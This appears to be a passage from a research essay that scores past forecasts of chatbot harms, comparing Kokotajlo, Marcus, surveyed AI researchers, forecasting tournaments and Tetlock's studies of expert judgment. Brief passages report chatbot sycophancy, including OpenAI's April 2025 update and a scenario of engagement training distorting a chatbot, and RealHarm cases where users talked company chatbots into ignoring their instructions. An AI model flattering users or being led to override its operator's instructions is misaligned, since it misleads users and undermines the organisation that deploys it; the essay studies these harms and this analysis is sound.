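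In *RealHarm*, a narrower collection by Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), the most common hazard is instead misinformation, at more than a third of the total. The researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 text-chatbot cases in which they could see the conversation. Deliberate abuse caused 15 per cent of these incidents, compared with the 43 per cent under malicious use in *Whose Risks Count?*. The share is lower mostly because *RealHarm* recorded harm to the organisation that runs the chatbot, which in almost 90 per cent of cases was a damaged reputation, and so left out the losses of scam victims.

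That choice also brought up a problem missing from DeepMind's list. In about a tenth of the cases, a user had talked a company's chatbot into ignoring its instructions, for example into making promises the company had never approved. DeepMind's team had considered harm to users and the public, but not what users might do to the company.

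## How did people who made many predictions do?

DeepMind's list of 21 risks has no dates, so it shows how thoroughly DeepMind identified risks but not how well it could forecast them. A single correct dated prediction, such as Gary Marcus's forecast of a death, may be luck. Longer records are a better test. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AI to advance quickly, and Marcus, who expected it to run into its limits, both left such records. AI researchers as a group also recorded their worries in 2023.

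### Kokotajlo's story of the years to 2026

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a future history written for a workshop. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid starting from an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most stories about the future do.

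The method worked best on the technical part of the story. In 2021, when language models predicted text, Kokotajlo reasoned that companies would next train them to hold conversations, then let them write notes to themselves while working on a problem, then combine several models that check one another's work. He called these combinations "bureaucracies", and engineers now call very similar systems "agents". He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was each time and got lucky with the exact years.

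A story this detailed is bound to be wrong somewhere. If it made 35 independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true, about 28 would come true on average, and the chance of all 35 coming true would be 0.8³⁵, or roughly 0.04 per cent. Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge quickly from his account. He asked anyone who criticised him for this to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that had done better.

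In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and graded them with the rubric that others had used on Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. The results are below, with each year's average correctness out of 2, calculated from the grades.

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
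| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The post's total row lists 8 predictions as partly right and 6 as wrong, which does not match its yearly rows, and gives an average of 1.43. Either average is far above Asimov's 0.82, though Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most three. When the scores are multiplied by difficulty, Kokotajlo averages 3.37 out of 10 and Asimov 2.50.

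The reader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and decided which sentences counted as predictions, including "The hype is building". Still, every claim graded wrong was at least speculative when Kokotajlo made it, so he did not miss any easy predictions.

After skimming the grades, the reader also had the impression that specific technical claims had done better than claims about society. The best predictions included the computing power behind the largest training run of 2024. Among the worst was the claim that chatbots would stop growing quickly in 2024 because they had already captured most of their audience. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* likewise praised the essay as almost entirely right but noted that the predicted rise in AI propaganda had not come.

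Some of Kokotajlo's technical predictions were also wrong. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but they did not. He thought developers would build useful agents by training models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they used mathematics, programming and web research problems instead. He also predicted that AI that could play Diplomacy well and American limits on chip exports to China would arrive about two years later than they did.

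Only some of his claims concern the harms in question here. On the four-mark scale they come out as follows.

| Claim, with the year he gave | Kind | Mechanism | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI-boosted fake campaigns lie behind much of the political content Americans see | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2024: some users have only a chatbot for a friend and think it conscious | Right | None given | None given | Partly right |
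| 2024: training for engagement visibly distorts a chatbot, and its maker fixes it | Right | Right | None given | Partly right |
| 2026: the internet splits into four ideological territories | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2026: AI costs some workers their jobs, but the economy looks much as it has in the past | Right | Cannot yet tell | Right | Right |

The essay's biggest error was about propaganda. It predicted that Russia and others would use language models to produce far more of it, and that by 2026 most people would live in one of four online territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party or Vladimir Putin. It also described a conservative Christian group with its own email program and payment system. Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, pointed out at the time that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news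 from social media, and he added her objection to the text.

Kokotajlo told Collier, "I think I basically missed this", though he thinks it happened to a lesser extent. In 2021 large technology companies seemed to him to lean left and moderate accordingly. He extended that trend and expected a conservative backlash, but he was wrong because the companies largely stopped. He also said hidden propaganda might be as large as he predicted, since the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. That may be true of fake posts, but not of the four territories, because separate email programs and payment systems would be hard to overlook.

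His best prediction about harm, made almost in passing, was a stereotype of a lonely man "whose only friend is a chatbot" and who believes the chatbot is conscious. He said the stereotype would have some basis in reality. Belief that the AI was conscious was later the most common theme in the delusion reports of 2025 and 2026. But he expected the stereotype to reduce people's enthusiasm for chatbots, which it did not. The people harmed also did not all fit the stereotype; they included an accountant and schoolchildren.

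Kokotajlo also imagined a company that rewards its chatbot for long conversations, finds it stalling to keep people talking, and adjusts the reward. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 was very similar, except that the reward was based on users' ratings instead of conversation length. He thought such faults would be easy to correct once people noticed them. OpenAI did withdraw the update within days, but milder sycophancy existed before it and remained afterwards.

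### Marcus on harms and on limits

In 2022 and 2023, Marcus made predictions about the damage chatbots would do and about what the technology could not do. These need separate scores because a critic can be right that chatbots are unreliable but wrong about the consequences.

Marcus published his main list of predictions about GPT-4's limits, *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, on 25 December 2022, less than three months before the model came out. The table groups its seven predictions and adds his dated warnings about harm.

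| Date | Prediction | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Chatbots could cause an avalanche of misinformation | Right about kind; size wrong for the 2024 elections, cannot yet tell for chatbots' own errors |
| December 2022 | A first death tied to a chatbot will come in 2023 | Right about kind and timing |
| Early 2023 | Floods of machine-written lies could end web search | Partly right about kind; wrong about size |
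| April 2023 | More such deaths will follow, perhaps hundreds or thousands | Right about kind; cannot yet tell about size |
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will still make foolish errors, reason unreliably and invent facts | Right |
| December 2022 | Other programs will not be able to depend on GPT-4's output | Partly right |
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will not be a general intelligence, and aligning it with human wishes will remain unsolved | Right |
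| December 2022 | Language models will be only part of any eventual general intelligence | Cannot yet tell |

The phrase "avalanche of misinformation" comes from the subtitle of his Scientific American article, and the warning about search comes from the subtitle of *What Google Should Really Be Worried About* in Communications of the ACM. Editors often write subtitles, so the wording may be stronger than his own. Both subtitles also use "could", which makes the predictions hard to refute. The web did fill with easily produced text, and many invented references ended up in scientific papers, but people still search the web.

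In his later essay on chatbot deaths, Marcus recalled warning of a decaying web, the mass spread of misinformation and more online scams, and wrote that "it's all happening". The evidence supports him on scams but is much weaker on misinformation in elections.

His predictions about GPT-4 were sound but cautious, since ChatGPT's faults were already visible. His forecast of a death was riskier.

In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) judged that his seven predictions had largely held for every model released in 2024, with the last still pending. That would suggest these faults belonged to the whole approach rather than to one model. As of late 2026, his judgment needs revising. Models still invent facts, though less often. But AI assistants now routinely operate other software, and models can prove famous open theorems, which does not fit a general claim that their mathematical reasoning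 is unreliable.

Marcus's record is hard to agree on, as a 2022 dispute illustrates. He had published lists of questions that versions of GPT got wrong, and Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* pointed out that later versions soon got most of them right. Marcus accepted that later versions were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he defended his track record as remarkably good, arguing that his core claims still held.

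Both had a point. The specific examples could be checked, and most no longer hold. The core claim still stands because no single corrected answer counts as evidence against it, but for the same reason it gave a reader in 2022 little idea of how good the models would become. It would have been more useful if it had specified an error rate and a year.

The same difficulty affects Marcus's prediction that making language models bigger would eventually stop being enough to improve them. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he thought comments from industry insiders in late 2024 had confirmed it. Kokotajlo had predicted much the same change in 2021, writing that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about making them work longer on each answer. Marcus saw the change as evidence of a limit, whereas Kokotajlo had expected it as the next step. Progress since then has been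 fast, which fits Kokotajlo's view better, though Marcus can still fairly say that size alone was not enough.

The most complete scoring of Marcus comes from davegoldblatt (2026), who extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 newsletter posts published since May 2022 and checked them against the evidence as of March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, and his specific, technical criticisms were the most accurate. This agrees with the impression of the reader who graded Kokotajlo.

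Claude and ChatGPT did the scoring, however, and language models have been poor at it. When the same reader had OpenAI's o3-mini grade some of Kokotajlo's claims, its marks for correctness differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. That model was weaker than those of 2026 and could not search the web. A simple count of right and wrong predictions also doesn't account for difficulty, so a writer who repeats a safe claim in fifty posts gets credit for it fifty times.

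### What AI researchers worried about

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79 per cent.

In the full ranking of scenarios in the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), people spending less time with one another because they spend more with AI came eighth. More than 30 per cent of researchers, but no more than about half, were substantially or extremely concerned about it. The table compares some of the scenarios with the record so far.

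| Rank | Scenario | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False information spreads easily | Costly frauds and sexual deepfakes; few AI fakes in the 2024 elections |
| 2 | AI manipulates public opinion | Chatbots change views in experiments; no documented campaign has done so at scale |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers control their people with AI | Cannot yet tell |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality | No clear sign in pay; young workers find fewer jobs in exposed occupations |
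| 6 | Biased systems make injustice worse | Many recorded incidents |
| 8 | People interact less with other people | Perhaps a million ChatGPT users a week show heightened attachment; average effects on social contact look very small |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people powerless | Has not happened |

The ranking did a poor job of predicting where the first serious cases would appear. Researchers ranked opinion manipulation far above the loss of human contact, yet chatbot companions have led to grieving users, lawsuits and new laws, while nobody has documented a covert AI campaign that measurably changed public opinion. The low rank for mass automation looks sensible so far.

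The 11 scenarios did not include some of the best-documented harms, such as chatbots strengthening a user's delusions, encouraging a suicide, or giving a wrong answer to someone who trusts them. Researchers could add a concern of their own, but only 115 did.

The researchers rated their concern over the thirty years to 2053. Grace and colleagues also note that a scenario may deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers don't distinguish the two. A researcher could worry greatly about engineered viruses, the example in another scenario, without expecting one by 2026. The ranking therefore can't be judged wrong as a forecast, but it could still have misled a company that used it to decide what to monitor first.

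The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, criticised the ranking for the opposite reason. He thought deepfakes were trivial compared with the risk of extinction, to which the same researchers gave a median chance of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. He suspected that many of them were naming socially normal worries, or were thinking of present-day AI in one answer and far more capable AI in another.

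That suspicion is plausible, because publishing papers on machine learning does not make someone an expert on elections or loneliness. Only about a tenth of the respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. More than half of those asked believed that the public's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

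The order of worries was similar more than a year later. In a survey of AI researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025), 77 per cent were concerned about misinformation and 47 per cent about reduced social interaction, though Character.AI was already facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death. A more varied group of experts may have been quicker to see the danger to relationships. When the research centre Imagining the Digital Future asked experts and the public about AI's effects by 2040, the experts were more worried than the public about people's relationships with one another.

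The researchers underestimated progress in their own field. They gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, 24 years before that date. The proof may not strictly count, because the question specified no human help.

Their forecasts also changed with how the question was asked. Researchers asked for the year when there would be a 50 per cent chance that machines outperform people at every task gave a date about 17 years away. Those asked instead for probabilities in fixed years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away. Questions about every task and every occupation ought to have much the same answer, but the forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues conclude that such answers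 are not a reliable guide to the truth, though they consider AI researchers among the people best placed to guess.

### Forecasting tournaments and prediction sites

Forecasting tournaments should settle arguments like these, because they collect probabilities on questions with clear answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament on threats to humanity for superforecasters and subject experts. Its best-known question on AI was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts.

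That eightfold gap is almost useless for scoring the two groups. The forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case the Brier scores will be 0.0038², or about 0.00001, and 0.03², or 0.0009, so both groups will look nearly perfect.

In 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site where users post probabilities, was that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks) would arrive in 2039. By 2025, the median had moved to 2031.

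Neither question has much bearing on propaganda, reliance or delusions. Forecasting sites could have asked about these harms. In 2023, for example, a site could have asked whether AI would account for more than 5 per cent of the election misinformation that fact-checkers examined on Meta's platforms in 2024. Meta reported less than 1 per cent. A forecaster who had put the chance at 80 per cent would have scored 0.64, and one who had put it at 10 per cent would have scored 0.01. Published probabilities on that question would have distinguished Marcus from sceptics such as Simon, Altay and Mercier more clearly than the essays either side wrote.

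## Which sources and ways of reasoning were most reliable?

Few of the early writers published probabilities, so the best way to compare them is by the marks their claims earned. Each group of four symbols in the table gives the marks for kind, mechanism, size and timing, in that order. R means right, P partly right, W wrong and ? cannot yet tell. A dash means the writers made no checkable claim on that point, and an empty cell means they said little or nothing about the harm. Where a class of source made several claims about one harm, the marks are for the main one.

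### Eight kinds of source

| Source | Propaganda | False answers | Dependence | Delusion and suicide | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | R P – – | R R – – | R P – – | P ? – – | R ? R R |
| Academic critics | | P P – – | | | |
| Security analysts | R R – – | | | | |
| Clinicians | | | | R P – – | |
| Economists | | | | | P ? ? ? |
| Surveyed AI researchers | P – – ? | | P – – ? | | ? – – ? |
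| Commentators | P W W W | R – ? – | R – – P | R ? – R | R R ? – |
| Sceptics | R P R – | P W ? – | P ? – – | | |

Kokotajlo counts as a commentator here, as do the writers and illustrators who protested in 2023. The DeepMind team were the sceptics on jobs, so their claim that mass unemployment was unlikely appears only in the laboratories' row. Atleson, a regulator's lawyer, does not fit any of the classes.

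The classes hardly differ in their marks for predicting the right kind of harm. Of the 20 filled cells, 11 are right about the kind, eight are partly right, one is undecided and none is wrong, because a statement that something could happen is seldom proved wrong. Size would be a better test, but only three cells have a settled mark for it. DeepMind's team was right that unemployment would stay low, the sceptics were right that AI would not upend the 2024 elections, and the commentators who predicted upheaval were wrong. Both correct predictions were that AI would have little effect. No prediction of a large harm has yet been shown to be right about its size, mostly because so few of them gave one.

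Laboratories have the best row in the table, but four of its five cells are based on DeepMind's list of 21 risks, which drew on other people's research. Laboratories were also better at listing risks than at prioritizing them. OpenAI could observe real customers from 2020, but it still aimed its first safeguards at political content and malware.

Security analysts, clinicians and academic critics each wrote mainly about the harm they knew best, and all of them identified the kind of harm correctly. The economists' cell looks poor because it marks Goldman Sachs's estimate, which will remain unresolved into the 2030s. The exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues would be marked R P ? –. Commentators vary most, from those who expected chaos in 2024 to Marcus, who correctly predicted the year of a death. Knowing that a warning came from a commentator is therefore little help in deciding whether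 to believe it.

The sceptics' record on false answers rests on a passage in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). In that article, Simon, Altay and Mercier mainly disputed the fear of deliberate falsehood and set chatbots' accidental errors aside as beyond its scope. They did say that some people with poor online skills would be misled, but saw no clear route by which honest users' mistakes could spread and put society at significant risk. They noted that newer models were making fewer errors and that publishers would probably check what they printed. Error rates did fall, but lawyers and scientists, who do not typically have poor online skills, included invented references in court filings and journal articles, which is the kind of route the three had not seen.

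### Seven ways of arguing

Many of these writers were right about one harm and wrong about another, so their reasoning may be a better guide to their accuracy than their profession. Most of what they wrote relies on seven arguments.

| Argument | Best success | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a model can do something, so people will use it for that. | Security analysts expected propagandists to pick and edit a model's drafts, and they did. | OpenAI feared unskilled abusers of GPT-2, then found only a handful of explicit plans in the forums it watched. |
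| Cost: if something gets cheaper, there will be more of it and it will do more harm. | Clients bought less freelance writing and illustration once software could do the work. | Cheap falsehoods did not upend the 2024 elections. |
| Psychology: people treat a human-like program as a person, so they will trust it and confide in it. | DeepMind's team expected people to confide in a program because it would not judge them, and many young Americans now do so in secret. | People who typed to ChatGPT became more dependent than people who heard it speak. |
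| Precedent: what has happened to a few people will happen to many. | Replika's users grieved for a chatbot before ChatGPT's users became attached to theirs. | Russia's fake accounts of 2016 led people to expect AI to swing elections. |
| Exposure: if a model can do much of a job, people who do that job will lose it. | The ratings picked out the occupations where young people's employment later fell. | Goldman's 300 million became a headline about jobs on the chopping block. |
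| Scenario: write the most plausible next year, assume it has happened, and repeat. | Kokotajlo described a chatbot that its training for engagement had distorted, and a company that had to correct it. | He also described an internet split into four ideological territories. |
| Base rates: a new tool will probably change about as much as similar tools did. | Sceptics used the record of political advertising to predict a small effect on elections. | That record gave no hint that one conversation with a chatbot could move opposing voters by about 10 points. |

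Capability and cost arguments deal only with supply. Harm also requires someone to want the product and, in some cases, someone else to be deceived by it. The cost argument proved right within months where buyers were already waiting, as on the freelance websites. The exposure argument has a similar gap. Researchers can use it to rank occupations, but they cannot estimate job losses without knowing how much more work customers will buy.

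The base-rate argument gave the sceptics their best result, and part of it is simple arithmetic. Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that people read far more reliable news than false news. Suppose a share s of what they read is false. If AI makes both kinds more appealing, the extra false reading will match the extra reliable reading only if the appeal of false stories grows

(1 − s) / s

times as much. With s at 1 per cent that is 99 times, and with s at 5 per cent it is 19 times, close to the range of 20 to 100 that the three researchers gave. It is a generous test, though. The false share of people's reading starts to rise as soon as false stories gain proportionally more appeal than reliable ones, long before the gap reaches twentyfold.

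Base rates also depend on the comparison chosen. In their 2025 review, Simon and Altay considered whether an AI companion might sway its user's politics by comparing it to a romantic partner. Partners seldom change each other's politics much and mostly choose someone who already agrees with them. The comparison is clever, but couples have years to learn where they disagree and to stop discussing it. Experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate suggest that chatbots can sway people's politics, although the participants were paid to hear the arguments.

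### Does watching people beat testing machines?

The table suggests that warnings based on how people have behaved deserve more trust than warnings based on what a model can do. Dependence on chatbots is one example. ELIZA's users confided in a program in the 1960s, and Replika's users were in mourning before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Medicine is another example. In the British trial, models did far better on their own than the people who used them, which nobody would have predicted from the models' ability alone.

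Warnings about propaganda also started from observed behaviour, but they were less reliable. Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues compared GPT-3 with a real operation, Russia's Internet Research Agency. OpenAI limited the length of its model's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles, but the limits made little difference.

Most of what people knew about Russian influence in 2016 concerned the sender. Facebook said that 126 million of its users could have seen the Russian material. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that at least 32 million Americans could have seen it on Twitter, and was the first to study the receivers. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users over the course of the campaign and linked their answers to the posts in each person's feed.

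One per cent of these users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian accounts, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the final month an average feed held about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median user saw none. People who called themselves strong Republicans, most of whom presumably backed Trump already, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

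The study's heaviest exposure fell on one per cent of its 1,496 people, or about 15, which is too few to say much about. It also covers only one platform and compares people who differed in ways other than their exposure. But its findings fit those of the advertising experiments, and they make the best-known precedent for AI propaganda evidence for the sceptics' view. The study came out in January 2023, the same month as the report by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, so earlier writers could not have used it.

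The rule therefore applies only to the behaviour of the people who would be harmed. Researchers could read what Replika's users themselves wrote, whereas commentators on the Russian accounts saw an organisation trying to do harm and assumed that it had succeeded.

The more basic difference between the two cases is whether the harm had to get past someone's resistance. A Replika user had chosen the program and kept returning to it, so nothing stood in the way of the attachment. A voter has not asked for a propagandist's post, may never notice it, and usually has loyalties that it would have to overcome. Most of the other harms can be sorted the same way. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a precedent wants to be given one, and a man with a grand theory wants to hear that it is right. The pupils who made nude images of their classmates needed only photographs, not the girls' cooperation.

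Fraud looks like an exception, since nobody wants to be cheated and yet chatbots have helped fraudsters a good deal. This is probably because a fraudster needs to persuade far fewer people than a political campaign does, so resistance to persuasion protects an electorate much better than it protects its most trusting members. A fraudster does well if ten of the 1,000 people who reply to a scam pay, but a campaign that changed ten minds in every 1,000 conversations would need a million conversations to gain 10,000 votes.

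The sceptics already had most of this reasoning. Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued that extra supply matters only where demand is unmet. By that test, a supply of free, patient listeners available at three in the morning would matter, because millions of people wanted such a listener and could not get one. The three mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale, but only as a way to feed them misinformation, and they left the idea out because it was "entirely speculative" at the time.

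Such a rule is easy to devise after the results are known, and five or six harms are too few to test it. But it does predict that if a company or government built political persuasion into a chatbot that people already use and trust, users would resist it less, and it would have a larger effect than posts or advertisements. If votes moved no more than they do after ordinary advertising, that would be evidence against the rule.

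### What Tetlock found about experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of how well experts predict public events, which began in the mid-1980s and lasted almost 20 years. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions, according to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), an essay Tetlock wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a total above 82,000, probably because it counts separately the probabilities that experts gave for each question's three possible outcomes.

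*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the resulting book, gives an example of the questions. An expert would divide ten points among economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, and above 3.25 per cent. Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration and for what he called discrimination, which is much the same as resolution.

The average expert barely beat a guesser who gave every outcome the same chance, and did slightly worse than a formula that always predicted more of the same. Overconfidence was a large part of the trouble. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events which experts called 90 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. On the Brier score this gives an average of

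0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25,

exactly what a person scores by answering 50 per cent to everything. An expert who had said 70 per cent would have averaged 0.21.

The study doesn't prove that experts know nothing, though people often cite it as if it did. Collins points out that undergraduates who answered the same kind of question did far worse than the experts. He also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that random guessing looked better than it should have because the questions were hard and offered only sensible answers. A random guesser could not, for example, predict growth of a million per cent.

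Good forecasters differed from bad ones most in how they thought. Those Tetlock called foxes, who combined many small, sometimes conflicting ideas, were more accurate than those he called hedgehogs, who explained everything through one big idea. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59 per cent of the amount that Bayes' rule requires, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs. Hedgehogs were wrong in different directions, so a group's average forecast was more accurate than 95 per cent of its members.

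Nobody has tested the early writers on chatbots as forecasters, so it is hard to sort them into the two camps. Goldstein and colleagues write like foxes, describing their scenarios as possibilities and listing what they did not know, while those who predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon" do not. But cautious wording also protects a writer from ever being marked wrong. A safer conclusion is that the public probably met the least reliable warnings first, since Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the media favour confident pundits, who are on average the worse forecasters.

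### Specialists inside and outside their fields

On average, Tetlock's experts were no more accurate on their own subject than on other people's, but this may be because two opposite effects cancelled out. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, foxes did better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs did worse, perhaps because they had more material to defend their big idea with.

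A later study found that whether specialists forecast better than non-specialists also depends on the subject. Tetlock asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead, and the last deadline passed in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. On which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057 (lower is better). On which borders would change, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance.

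Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger they study, since alarm makes their work look important, but on nuclear weapons they found the opposite. When specialists thought a country more likely than not to acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-specialists. The samples were only 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country. The results for nuclear weapons and borders probably differ because a bomb requires enriched uranium and years of visible work, while one war or referendum can move a border.

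If that is right, a specialist's warning about chatbots deserves most trust where the subject has a stable mechanism that outsiders don't know. Østergaard's editorial fits, because psychiatrists know how delusions take up each new technology. So does the security analysts' account of how a propaganda team divides its work. Predicting an election result is more like predicting a border. The AI researchers who ranked opinion manipulation second among their worries had no special training in judging voters. Simon and Altay similarly complain that politicians and journalists treat computer scientists as authorities on what AI will do to society because they know how AI works.

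AI specialists had only a modest advantage in forecasting their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that had been settled. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent from the superforecasters. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Experts had given it an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

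In the same tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a rule that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The early warnings about chatbots covered both slow and fast changes. "No change" was a good prediction for national totals such as votes cast and people in work, which have moved little, but a very poor prediction for what models could do or how many people would use them. Kokotajlo came closer than most on both counts, expecting an ordinary-looking economy in 2026 and hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users. He told Collier that his estimate of chatbot users was, if anything, too low.

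His method is harder to recommend given Tetlock's evidence. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them split the question into detailed stories with election results, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes, because each story seemed likelier once they had pictured it. Even after the probabilities were scaled down to add up to 1, the foxes' accuracy had fallen to the level of the hedgehogs'.

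Kokotajlo avoided that trap by attaching no probabilities to his story. He told Collier that scenarios complement ordinary forecasting, and that writing one had raised questions he had not considered, such as how chatbots would come to describe themselves. This matches Tetlock's view that experts are good at imagining futures but bad at weighing them. Scenarios are useful for finding risks that a list has missed, but not for deciding how much to worry about them.

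### How few independent tests there were

The table's twenty filled cells overstate the amount of independent evidence, because some of the same people wrote for several classes of source. Miles Brundage worked on OpenAI's 2019 report about GPT-2 and on its 2022 account of misuse. Tyna Eloundou also worked on the 2022 account, then led the study of jobs exposed to language models, which is counted here as economists' work. OpenAI, Georgetown and Stanford wrote the main 2023 report on propaganda together. DeepMind's team drew its list of risks largely from earlier research, including work by the academic critics.

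When writers borrow from each other, their hits and misses come in clusters. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations a cluster is worth with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between them. Five warnings about propaganda with a correlation of 0.8, an invented figure, would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. If the shared argument is right, all five look wise, and if it is wrong, all five look foolish.

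The clinicians' good rating is based on a single editorial, by Østergaard. If only half of clinicians' warnings came true, they would still have an even chance of a perfect record after one warning. The editorial is also easy to find because cases followed, while a psychiatrist's 2023 warning about something that never happened would be much harder to trace.

Sceptics have a related problem, because they mostly respond to other people's warnings. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote about misinformation in response to claims by Marcus, Goldstein and others. Hardly anyone was warning loudly about delusions in 2023, and no sceptic replied. Sceptics are therefore judged mostly on elections, where decades of research on persuasion supported their view.

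Forecasters who predict that little will happen also score well until something does. In the long-range study, the specialists on nuclear weapons gave a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13 per cent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if war had broken out in that period, the specialists did worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). The sceptics' record on elections has the same weakness, since a single campaign shown to have swung a national vote with chatbots would undo much of it.
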